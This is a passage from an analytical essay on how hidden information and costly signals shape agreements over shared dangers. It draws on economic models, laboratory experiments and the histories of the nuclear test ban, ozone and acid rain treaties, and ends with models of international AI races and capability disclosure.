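The best-known model of this kind of persuasion comes from Hermalin (1998), *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, which is about how a leader can get rational people to follow her when she has a reason to mislead them. As *Leading the Ignorant* summarises the model, the leader of a team knows how much a project will return and benefits when the others work harder, so they have reason to doubt her if she only praises the project. She convinces them by visibly working harder herself when the return is high. In the running example, the laggard would be the leader in this sense.

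Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested a simple version with 192 students in Nottingham. Players were paired, and each could keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal chance, and the first mover always knew which amount it would be.

When the return is 30 pence, a player who contributes 40 pence loses 10, but both players are better off if both contribute. If both know that the return is 30, neither contributes. If only the first mover knows the return and the second mover can see what the first one does, the second mover can infer from a contribution that the return is either 30 or 60. The average is 45, which is more than the 40 pence it could keep, so the second mover contributes too. The first mover therefore contributes when the return is 30, because it expects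 60 pence from two contributions instead of the 40 it could keep. When the return is 0, the first mover would lose its 40 pence by contributing and gain nothing from being copied, so it has no reason to mislead the second mover.

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When only the first mover knew the return, letting the second mover see the first one's choice raised total contributions by about half. With a return of 30, first movers contributed 75% of the time when the second mover could see their choice and 15% when not. Second movers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals.

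The second player might copy the first player's contribution out of fairness instead of learning about the return from it. To check this, Potters and colleagues ran the same game with the return known to both players. In that version, letting the second player see the first player's choice made no difference to total contributions, so the first player's contribution seems to have influenced the second in the original game by conveying information.

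The result may not fully apply to a shared danger. Potters and colleagues point out that Hermalin's model leaves out the possibility that one person's contribution makes others contribute less. When the model allows for this, moving in sequence often lowers total contributions. A state that sees its rival slow down may likewise conclude both that the danger is real and that the rival has already dealt with part of it.

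### Early and delayed action on climate change

*Signaling in International Environmental Agreements* (Jakob and Lessmann, 2011) applies costly signals to a deal in which industrialised countries (the North) pay developing countries (the South) to cut emissions. The South will not cut emissions without payment, so a worried North wants the South to know how worried it is. In the waiting games described earlier, worried countries hid their concern so that others would act first.

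In a numerical example, the South's cuts cost it 3 and are worth 1 to the South, 6 to a worried North and 3 to an unworried North. Either side could sign the deal and cheat for a fifth of its duration before anyone noticed. A worried North would keep a promise to pay about 3.3 for the cuts, which leaves both sides better off. An unworried North would make the same promise and cheat. The South will take that risk only if it thinks the North is at least 39% likely to be worried.

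If the South is more doubtful than that, the North can cut its own emissions first. This costs the North 8 and protects it as much as the South's cuts would, so its net loss is 2 if it is worried and 5 if it isn't. Once the South trusts it, a worried North gains about 2.7 from the deal that follows, which more than covers its loss. An unworried North could gain only 0.6 by cheating, so it has no reason to cut first.

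Early action stops working as a signal if the deal is too short or too long compared with the period of early action. If the deal is too short, even a worried North will not act early. If it lasts more than about eight times as long as the period of early action, an unworried North would act early for the chance to cheat later.

The South can send the opposite signal by delaying. If the North thinks the South probably values the cuts at 2, it offers a payment of only 2.4. A South that values them at 1 needs at least 2.5 to cooperate honestly. It shows that it needs more by not cooperating in the first period, and it gets 3.3 in the second. A South that values the cuts at 2 would rather cooperate from the start, as long as the second period does not matter much more than the first.

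In this model, the South learns nothing about the North's concern from a signature alone, because a country can sign and then cheat. Actual cuts are some evidence of concern, but a worried North that makes them gains only about 0.7 in total over the two periods, compared with the 2.7 it would have gained in each period if the South had known its concern from the beginning.

In Jakob and Lessmann's model, the hidden information is how much one region cares, and learning this need not help the other region understand its own interests. They contrast this with a 2004 model by Brandt in which countries tend to have similar costs of cutting emissions. In that model, a country that discovers its costs are low can act early to show others that theirs are probably low too. Evidence about a shared danger would work the same way. Brandt and Nannerup (2013) suggest that private information about climate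 damage can also lead a country to invest too much in its own climate policy before an agreement.

### When an early commitment makes agreement less likely

After the Copenhagen climate talks failed to produce a treaty in 2009, the European Union kept its own target of cutting emissions by 20% to 30% by 2020. Jakob and Lessmann's model gives a reason to expect such a step to help later talks. *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Konrad and Thum, 2014) reaches the opposite conclusion, because it finds that a unilateral commitment reduces the gains left to negotiate and therefore the chance of an efficient agreement.

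*To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) sets out a version of the model that shows why. Two parties can each contribute to a common good. A contribution is worth 10 to each of them and costs the contributor 10 plus an extra amount that only the contributor knows. This extra amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. Nobody gains by contributing alone, but the two contributions together are always worth their cost. The first party proposes a payment to or from the second. If the second accepts, both contribute.

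If the first party's extra cost is 4, then without a commitment it does best to ask for a payment of 2, which would leave it with a gain of 10 − 4 + 2 = 8. The second party accepts if its own extra cost is at most 8, so the chance of agreement is 80%.

Now suppose the first party has already committed to contribute. The second party gets 10 from this whatever it does, so it will contribute only if the first party covers its whole extra cost. The first party's best offer is 5, and the chance of agreement falls to 50%. The first party has less to gain from a deal than before, so it accepts a higher risk of refusal to get a better price. Averaged over all the costs the first party might have, the chance of agreement is 75% without a commitment and 50% with one.

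Fewer agreements do not always mean less protection, because a committed party contributes even if the talks fail. In this example, both versions produce an average of one and a half contributions and the same average joint gain. However, the commitment leaves the first party about 8.3 worse off on average and the second party better off by the same amount, so the first party has little reason to make it.

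Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction in the laboratory with 360 participants, some of whom had to commit in advance. When players could contribute only through a deal or a prior commitment, 72% of offers succeeded without a commitment and 36% with one. When players could also contribute after a refusal, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. When they could chat for three minutes before bargaining, agreement became much more common in both versions, and the commitment again made a significant difference.

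The two results conflict less than they seem to, because early action reveals information in only one of the models. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the rules impose the commitment on the first party whatever its costs, so the second party learns nothing from it. In Jakob and Lessmann's model, the North chooses whether to act early and would do so only if it were worried, so early action reveals that it is.

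The models also differ in what remains to be negotiated. In Jakob and Lessmann's model, the North cuts emissions in one period and bargains about the next, so its early cuts do not replace the deal. In Konrad and Thum's model, the committed party gives away the contribution it could have traded.

The same thing can happen in the running example. In the version where both parties are openly alarmed and each party's restraint removes half the danger, an agreement produces a joint gain of 70, and the leader will sign without being paid. If the laggard first restrains itself permanently, the leader can free ride and will sign only for a payment of at least 35, although its signature would then add a joint gain of only 10.

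An alarmed laggard should therefore prove its alarm with a sacrifice that still leaves it long-term restraint to offer in the talks. A short pause that it would end if the talks failed could do this, as long as the pause lowered its payoff by at least 7.5.

### Why silence does not always reveal bad news

Showing the evidence wastes nothing, but it may expose secrets a rival could exploit. In the running example, an alarmed laggard is better off making the smallest convincing sacrifice than publishing its results if publication would harm it by more than 7.5. It may still have to publish if the leader doubts its scientists.

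When evidence can be verified, silence should also be informative. As explained earlier, every party except the one with the least alarming result has a reason to show what it has, so silence should imply that result. Economists call this argument unravelling, and Vosooghi and Caparrós trace it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. If a party instead wants to seem unworried, its silence implies the most alarming result.

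The argument fails if a silent party may have nothing to show. Suppose a regulator will restrict the leader's work if it puts the danger above 0.6, and the leader has run a test that is right 75% of the time. If the regulator knows about the test, it treats silence as an alarming result and puts the danger at 0.75. But if it thinks there is an even chance that the leader never ran the test, its estimate after silence is

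(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / [(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25)] = 0.58

The regulator does nothing, and a leader with an alarming result can hide it without consequence. A rule requiring laboratories to announce which tests they had run, even without the results, would prevent this.

### A well-meaning panel that stays silent

Vosooghi and Caparrós show that an assessor may exploit the same doubt for good reasons. In their model, an IPCC-like panel can withhold findings but not invent them. Countries left to themselves do too little, so the panel wants them to think the harm from emissions is large.

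Suppose the harm lies on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and the panel has a 75% chance of discovering it. In equilibrium the panel publishes any finding above one third and stays silent about the rest. When countries hear nothing, there are two equally likely explanations. In 25% of cases the panel found nothing, and the harm is 0.5 on average. In another 25% it found a harm below one third, which averages one sixth. The countries' estimate is therefore

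(1/2 + 1/6) / 2 = 1/3

A panel that finds a harm of 0.2 stays silent, because the countries will then act as if the harm were 0.33. A panel that finds a harm of 0.4 publishes it because silence would lower the countries' estimate to 0.33, even though they originally expected 0.5 and will now do less.

If θ is the chance that the panel discovers the harm, the general formula for the threshold is

1 − 1/θ + √(1 − θ)/θ

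| Chance that the panel discovers the harm | It hides findings below | How often it hides a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% |

A better-informed panel hides a narrower range of findings, and a perfectly informed one hides nothing. But raising the panel's chance of discovery from 50% to 75% makes concealment slightly more common, because the panel more often has findings to hide. Vosooghi and Caparrós argue that countries would gain by making the panel as well informed as possible, for example by paying for more research. They also find that a perfectly informed panel cannot gain by delaying its report, since countries would take the delay to mean the harm is small.

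In practice the IPCC reviews published research, so it has few secrets. Vosooghi and Caparrós interpret its choice as whether to bring a finding to policymakers' attention. A government with expert advisers could read the original papers, which would make withholding a finding less effective than it is in the model.

### Certification before the talks

An agency could remove the doubt about silence by checking each party's information before negotiations begin. In *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information*, Slechten asks whether countries would agree to such checks. In her model, two countries negotiate over pollution cuts, and the hidden fact is each country's cost of making them, which is a private value, unlike the size of the danger.

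As in the earlier bargaining models, a low-cost country has a reason to exaggerate its costs. Without certification, an efficient voluntary agreement is possible only if a country's highest possible cost is at most twice the lowest. When the range is wider, the agreement cannot pay low-cost countries enough to be honest and still attract high-cost ones.

If both countries had their costs certified, an efficient agreement would always be possible. They must decide whether to seek certification before they know their own costs. A country that accepts certification gives up the extra payment it might have earned by keeping a low cost secret. The table shows the results under Slechten's formulas, scaled so that an efficient agreement is worth 100 to the two countries together. Without an agreement, each would get 37.5.

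| Who certifies | Costs may differ by up to 3 times | Costs may differ by up to 39 times |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 48.0 each | 46.9 each |
| One country | 43.8 for that country, 56.3 for the other | 48.2 for that country, 49.1 for the other |
| Both countries | 50.0 each | 50.0 each |

In the middle column, both countries would be better off if both certified, but each does better by keeping its own cost secret whatever the other does. The country that waits for the other to certify gains the most, because it benefits from a more efficient agreement and still collects a payment for its private information. No division of the 100 can prevent this, because each country would need 56.3 to give up waiting.

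In the right-hand column, a country is much less likely to gain anything by keeping its cost secret, and the agreement the two countries would reach without certification is worse, so both certify. According to Slechten's thresholds, both certify only when costs may differ by a factor of about 27 or more. Between about 22 and 27, one country certifies and the other waits, or each leaves its choice to chance. Below about 22, neither certifies, even though the countries cannot reach an efficient agreement without certification once the factor exceeds two.

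The thresholds depend heavily on when countries learn their costs. In a simplified version where countries already know their costs, refusing certification reveals part of a country's private information, because it suggests that the country has low costs and hopes to be paid for them. In that version, certification can be acceptable to every kind of country once costs may differ by a factor of more than about 2.3.

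Countries agree to certification more often when it is less thorough and reveals only whether a country's cost parameter is above or below average, but the agreement that follows may still be inefficient. The main model assumes that the agency makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run. Slechten finds that moderate running costs change the thresholds but not the general pattern.

The laggard in the running example has less reason to wait. Without certification the leader always refuses to sign, so the laggard gains nothing from its secret. With certified evidence, the two would reach an agreement whenever both were alarmed, and this is worth an average of 0.3125 × 60 = 18.75 to the laggard. If certification exposes nothing else, a party that wants others to believe its warnings should accept certification more readily than one that profits from hiding its costs.

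### What a mediator can add

A mediator can listen to each party in confidence and decide how much to pass on. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study disputes in which the parties' strength is hidden. They find that a mediator improves on direct talks when the conflict is intense or the parties know little about each other. In their model, a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as many conflicts as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement.

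The mediator helps by not always revealing whether an opponent is weak or strong. In the earlier example of two countries disputing a prize of 100, a strong country expects 70 from fighting a weak opponent and 40 from fighting a strong one. If it learned that its opponent was weak, it would demand at least 70. But if the mediator recommends an even split in some cases where the opponent is weak and in others where it is strong, the recommendation does not reveal which it is. The strong country will then accept 50 as long as it thinks the chance that its opponent is weak is at most one-third.

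Mediation works only if each country trusts the mediator to keep its report secret and to follow the announced rule, even when that means letting some talks fail. If talks never failed, a weak country could claim to be strong without any risk.

Making the laggard's warning vaguer would not make it believable. To make the leader sign, a mediator would have to recommend an agreement more often when the laggard reported alarm. But a laggard with reassuring evidence would then report alarm too, just as it would to the leader. The mediator could help only by checking the laggard's evidence or ensuring that a false report would leave the laggard worse off.

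### Disclosure with conditions attached

Parties may be able to do without a mediator if they can bind themselves in advance. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies computer agents that can read each other's programs. Each agent can commit to reveal what it knows only if the other has made a suitable commitment. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes despite their private information.

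In the running example, an alarmed laggard would not publish its results if doing so would cause it more than 37.5 in harm, because the leader might turn out to be reassured. Suppose the laggard could instead commit to showing its results only to a leader whose own evidence was alarming and who was bound to sign if both sets of evidence were alarming. Every disclosure would then produce an agreement worth 60 to the laggard, so it would accept up to 60 in harm. If the leader could also bind itself not to exploit what it learned, disclosure might do the laggard almost no harm.

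The scheme works only if each party can verify the other's evidence and its promise. Software agents might do this by inspecting each other's code. A government can pass a law or sign a contract, but its rival cannot inspect its future decisions in the same way. A promise to forget a military secret would be especially hard to enforce.

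## What happened in past negotiations over ozone, nuclear tests and acid rain?

Governments held different evidence about the dangers of nuclear tests, ozone depletion and acid rain when they negotiated over them. All three sets of talks ended in treaties, but after very different delays. The records of these talks help show how much of the delay came from hidden evidence and how much from other causes.

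### Nuclear tests: the experts agree

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain considered a ban, but each feared that a rival could gain a military lead by testing in secret. Explosions in the air or sea are fairly easy to detect, but an underground explosion sends out seismic waves that can look like those of an earthquake.

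Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to design a system for detecting nuclear tests. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, the Soviet delegates made detection look easy, while the Western delegates stressed the difficulties. Each side's position fit its interests, since the Soviet Union wanted a ban with few foreign inspectors and the United States wanted strict controls.

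Even so, evidence changed minds when both sides could examine it. When the Soviet scientists gave optimistic figures for how far away microphones could pick up an explosion, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of past tests. The observations showed much shorter ranges, which the Soviet side accepted with minor changes.

The Soviet delegates proposed about 100 monitoring posts, while the Americans first calculated that 650 would be necessary. They settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, which they expected to identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit some of the rest. Estimates of these doubtful events ran from 20 a year on the Soviet side to 100 on the American side, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the attempt to ban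 all tests. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test in Nevada called Rainier.

### New data from one side

The United States exploded more bombs under Nevada in October 1958, and the seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier test had led its scientists to expect. American officials discussed the problem on 30 December and concluded, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, that the Geneva report's claims about five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones. They decided to tell the Soviet delegation before the press. Their chief negotiator, James Wadsworth, expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept the data. The officials treated the findings as a real problem in private, which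 is some evidence that they had not invented an excuse.

Wadsworth presented the findings on 5 January 1959. For most of that year the Soviets refused to consider them, saying the Americans had not used the type of seismometer agreed in Geneva. The Soviets had some reason for distrust. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency most doubtful about a ban, had announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected the Rainier test. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres.

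The two sides' scientists finally examined the new data together in late 1959 but could not agree on a joint report. Some of their disputes were technical, such as whether to count readings from distances at which the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. But Jacobson and Stein conclude in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that the Soviet scientists could not agree to anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. The lack of a joint report therefore does not show that the two groups held different beliefs, because the Soviet scientists were not free to say what they believed.

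The Americans could be just as distrustful. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported a signal as strong as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would make in Nevada. If the report was accurate, secret Soviet tests would be easier to detect than the Americans feared. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected it because it lacked confirming details, though Richards and Zavales consider it about right.

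They also find that the American alarm was badly mistaken. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. In 1960 the American and Soviet governments accepted a limit on underground tests at seismic magnitude 4.75 as part of a possible treaty. American experts equated that magnitude with about 20 kilotons, but at the main Soviet test site it later turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons. Neither government knew these facts at the time, so neither was hiding them.

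### Why did the talks stick on inspections?

In August 1959 Senator Humphrey (1959) told the US Senate that the number of inspections was the only major issue left. The two governments were still arguing about it more than three years later:

| Date | Yearly inspections in the Soviet Union that the United States wanted | What the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No fixed number |
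| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 of earlier proposals | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

The American figure fell partly because the evidence improved. In 1962 new research cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, which left fewer events to inspect. The Soviet offer did not rise. A National Security Archive collection of declassified documents (2003) quotes a possible reason from the memoirs of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

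This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Soviet Union was hiding its military weakness, and better seismology could not make that weakness safer to reveal. The two governments also concealed how they expected to gain. American science advisers had concluded in 1958 that further testing by both sides would erode the American lead, so a ban would help preserve it. While all three powers had suspended testing, the Soviet Union prepared a huge series of tests, which it began in September 1961.

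By the end, President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, and the Soviets had offered three. There may have been no deal to wait for, even though the gap looks small enough for a war of attrition. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the US Senate would have ratified the comprehensive treaty Kennedy proposed, and parts of the American government wanted to go on testing. Later events support their doubt. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded, yet the superpowers kept testing for decades.

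Hidden evidence explains even less of the delay in reaching the treaty they did sign, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. In 1958 the experts had agreed that tests in the air and at sea were easy to detect. Khrushchev rejected a ban limited to such tests when President Eisenhower proposed it in April 1959, but accepted a similar one in July 1963. The three powers signed the treaty on 5 August, almost five years after their negotiations began.

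Governments already knew how to detect explosions in the air before those years of delay. Khrushchev may have been holding out for a full ban, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments, and Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China not to build a bomb. The delay was harmful because the nuclear powers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year.

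### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, promising research and cooperation. The diplomatic history association ADST notes that the treaty contained very little about emissions. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

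Negotiations on limits began in late 1986 and produced the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It controlled eight chemicals and required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), later told the US Senate that the dangers it addressed rested "on scientific theories rather than on proven facts." He had reason to present his treaty as far-sighted, and the negotiators knew that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica, but they did not yet have firm proof of the cause.

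The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists organised by NASA, reported that proof in March 1988, six months after the signing. It also found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. By July 1989, a United Nations Environment Programme assessment (UNEP, 1989) put these losses at 3% to 5% in parts of the hemisphere since 1969. Governments then tightened the treaty and eventually extended it from eight chemicals to more than 90.

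So governments needed some evidence to reach an agreement, but not a settled estimate. They joined first and learned more later, as in the partial-learning models of climate treaties. The evidence more visibly influenced how strict the limits became than whether there were any.

### What did the producers know?

The CFC manufacturers had the clearest reason to play down the danger. In 1987 representatives of DuPont, a major producer, told Congress that the science was not yet conclusive. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* also quotes a letter to the Senate from DuPont's chairman, who saw no need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. It had refused to do so three weeks earlier, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

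DuPont may have changed its mind because of the Trends Panel. If so, its reversal looks like a costly signal, but outsiders could not tell how much it was giving up. A company that expects to sell the substitutes may lose little from a ban, and may gain if the ban binds its competitors. Manufacturers knew more than governments about how soon substitutes would be ready and what they would cost, which was probably the most important private information in the talks.

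Cheaper substitutes also reduce the evidence needed for an agreement. In the running example, a leader that would lose 80 by restraint signs only if it puts the chance of danger above 0.8. If a substitute cut that loss to 40, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and the parties could agree without any new science. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that governments helped push industry towards new technology, but argues that the usual account neglects the power that companies had because they controlled that technology.

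The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. Suppose joining costs a country 10 and its own restraint brings it protection worth only 4, so it would be better off by 6 if it stayed out. If each member that refuses to trade with it costs it 0.1, it will join once there are more than 60 members. Trade restrictions can thus make each country's best choice depend on what the others do, so a treaty that starts with enough members can attract the rest, whether or not the countries agree about the danger.

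In March 1989 European countries and the United States agreed to cut CFCs faster. Developing countries opposed the new timetable, citing both scientific uncertainty and the cost of substitutes. An outsider could not easily tell how much of their opposition came from doubts about the science and how much from concern about cost. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay, which addressed the objection about cost but not the one about science.

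### How much did the scientists matter?

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives scientists and their allies in government much of the credit for the ozone treaty. He calls them an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what governments should do about it. In his account, its members gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies.

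This would solve part of the communication problem in the bargaining models. An American diplomat might distrust a European one who plays down the danger, but scientists in both countries can check each other's measurements. They also publish most of their research, so they can't withhold findings as easily as the panel in Vosooghi and Caparrós's climate model can.

The difficulty is deciding who belonged to the network. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list based on Haas's work, includes Rowland and Molina but also Benedick, the American negotiator, and another senior US State Department official. If Benedick was a member, the network's influence is hard to separate from American power. A government that already wanted a treaty might also have chosen to listen to the experts who supported one.

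The nuclear talks show how much depends on scientists' freedom to disagree with their own governments. Seismologists on both sides understood the same physics, but in 1959 they did not agree on an estimate.

### Acid rain: from foreign lakes to German forests

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a newspaper article warning of acid rain. Power stations and factories release sulphur dioxide, which winds can carry across borders before it falls as acid. Sweden took the problem to a United Nations conference in 1972, and the European Environment Agency's *Sulphur dioxide* describes doubts that chimneys in England could kill fish in Scandinavia.

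An international study between 1972 and 1975 helped to answer that question, and European countries then set up a joint monitoring programme called EMEP. Its stations measured pollution in many countries, and its models traced the sulphur to its sources. This made the origin of the pollution verifiable, so a government could no longer plausibly claim that its pollution stayed at home. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, but it set no targets for cutting sulphur.

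The worst-affected countries were often not the biggest polluters. Jackman's 1982 newspaper report, *Ten billion dying trees*, states that about 250,000 tons of sulphur fell on Norway each year, including 60,000 from Britain. Even if Britain had accepted every figure, it would have paid for cleaner power stations while Norway gained the healthier lakes, so evidence of damage in Norway could not by itself make the cuts worthwhile for Britain.

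West Germany was also a major polluter and changed its position in the early 1980s. Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) warned that the country's own forests were dying. Sprinz and Wahl argue in *Reversing Course* that damage at home had to become a political issue before the West German government made large changes. The government then used international policy mainly to persuade other countries to follow.

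West Germany had learned about its own private value from an agreement. The early monitoring results had mostly concerned losses elsewhere and had not been enough to change its position. As in the models where countries learn who will suffer, the news mattered because it identified a polluter as a victim. The forests did not die on the scale that people feared, so the belief that changed West German policy was partly mistaken.

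In 1984 Canada and nine European countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% within a decade. Time's *A treaty to curb acid rain* reported that this "30% club" hoped to put pressure on others. In July 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol with the same target. The signatories a British minister listed for Parliament included West Germany and the Soviet Union but not Britain, Poland or the United States (Hansard, 1985). *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983) noted that British officials did not consider acid rain a serious problem in Britain.

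Binding cuts came 18 years after Odén's warning. Free riding and unequal damage explain much of this delay without private information, although governments did know more than their neighbours about what cuts would cost at home. It is also unclear how much the protocol achieved. Sulphur emissions in Europe have fallen by at least 80% from their peak, but countries also switched from coal to gas, and much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry collapsed after 1989. Some governments may have signed because they expected to meet the target anyway.

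### How the RAINS model shared out the cuts

A uniform cut of 30% is simple to negotiate but ignores where pollution lands. In the 1980s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, built a computer model called RAINS to compare alternatives. The model estimates where each country's emissions fall and compares the amount that lands with what local soils and lakes can tolerate. It then searches for the cheapest set of cuts that meets a chosen target.

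In a simple example of the calculation, country A emits 1 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, of which 3% falls on a region of lakes. Country B emits 500,000 tons, of which 8% falls there. The lakes receive 30,000 + 40,000 = 70,000 tons a year but can tolerate only 50,000. Each ton costs €200 to cut in A and €600 in B.

| Plan | Sulphur dioxide reaching the lakes | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
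|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut 30% | 49 thousand tons | €60 million | €90 million | €150 million |
| Cheapest plan | 50 thousand tons | €133 million | €0 | €133 million |

To keep one ton out of the lakes, A must cut about 33 tons at a cost of €6,667, while B must cut 12.5 tons at a cost of €7,500. The cheapest plan is therefore for A to make all the cuts. A would agree only if B paid it at least €73 million, and B would pay at most €90 million.

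Negotiators used RAINS to prepare a second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, which set different targets for different countries. The model let them see the consequences of a proposal without relying on each other's calculations. But it needed cost figures, which a country could overstate. In the example, A would escape the cuts by claiming a cost of more than €225 a ton, because cuts in B would then look cheaper. So even when countries agree on a model of how pollution travels, its results can still depend on private information about costs.

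### When do governments act on an assessment?

*Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, 2006) compared assessments of many environmental problems and found that three qualities mattered to their influence. An assessment needs to be salient (it bears on a decision its audience has to make), credible (the audience believes the science) and legitimate (the audience thinks the process was fair and took its interests into account). An earlier paper, *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues), stresses that audiences judge these qualities for themselves, so the same report may have all three in one country and lack them in another.

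This helps explain why Soviet officials accepted the 1958 detection report but resisted the data that followed it. Their own scientists had helped write the report, while the new measurements came from American tests and instruments. The acid rain evidence drew more attention in West Germany when it concerned German trees. EMEP's joint monitoring probably made its results seem fairer to countries that would have distrusted a Swedish study.

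However, the finding is hard to test. Researchers usually judge these qualities after they know what happened, so they may call an assessment legitimate because governments acted on it. A stricter test would have people rate assessments before the negotiations ended. Governments may also call a report unfair because they object to the cost of acting on it, in which case the conflict causes the low legitimacy rather than the reverse.

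Increasing a report's salience, credibility or legitimacy can also weaken one of the others, a trade-off that Cash, Clark and colleagues discuss in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. For example, if every government may choose some of the authors, more governments may consider the report fair, but scientists may trust it less.

### The treaties that never came about

All three cases ended in some kind of treaty, which makes them a poor sample for judging what leads to one. Suppose that governments face 100 shared dangers and have a joint assessment for 80 of them, and that half of the dangers with an assessment lead to a treaty, as do half of those without one. Someone who studied only the 50 treaties would find that 80% of them followed an assessment, and might credit the assessments even though the assessments made no difference.

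Failed negotiations would provide the comparison, but they leave fewer records. Talks that never start produce no transcripts, and a government that withheld alarming evidence has little reason to publish it later. If private information often prevents agreements, historians may be least likely to find the clearest examples. The failure to ban underground tests is a useful exception because the same negotiations produced another treaty and thousands of pages of documents.

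Even that record is uneven, because Jacobson and Stein interviewed President Eisenhower, most of the American scientists who took part, and British and United Nations officials, but list no Soviet participants. They inferred what the Soviet scientists could accept from how those scientists behaved. They also warn that a single case is hardly an adequate basis for general conclusions. Three cases are a better basis, but these three differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of hidden evidence.

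## What does this explain about agreements to restrain AI?

Any country with the right instruments could measure ozone loss or acid rain. The most advanced AI systems, by contrast, belong to a few companies, which know more than anyone else about what those systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Rivals may therefore lack information about each other's capabilities as well as about the danger, and sharing one kind of information can have very different effects from sharing the other.

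### When rivals learn how strong they are

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. Each state has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner uses the technology, and if it chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so with enmity of 0.9 the loser gets 0.1.

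The model also needs a measure of how much a small lead matters, which the researchers call decisiveness, or m. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × its lead in performance))

When m is low, luck can easily overcome a lead. When m is very high, the better performer always wins.

Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and that each state knows the other's capability. In equilibrium, the chance of disaster is:

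| Decisiveness | States equally capable | One state ahead by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 56% | 41% |
| m = 10 | 78% | 53% |
| The better performer always wins | 100% | 44% |

Equally capable states cut back on safety the most, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. A state that is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Disclosure therefore lowers the risk if it reveals a wide gap and raises it if it reveals a close race.

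When each state knows only its own capability, weak states take the most risk. They suspect that they are behind but cannot tell how far. Strong states are more careful because they are probably ahead. The next table averages over every capability the two states might have, again with enmity of 0.9, and assumes that the better performer always wins:

| What the states know | Capability anywhere from 0 to 1 | Capability anywhere from 0 to 2 |
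|---|---|---|
| Not even their own capability | 44% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 65% | 30% |
| Both capabilities | 63% | 38% |

Disclosure helps slightly when capabilities fall in the narrow range and does harm when they fall in the wide one. With private information, the worst cases arise when both states are weak, which is rare if capabilities vary widely, but with public information they arise whenever the states have similar capabilities, whether weak or strong.

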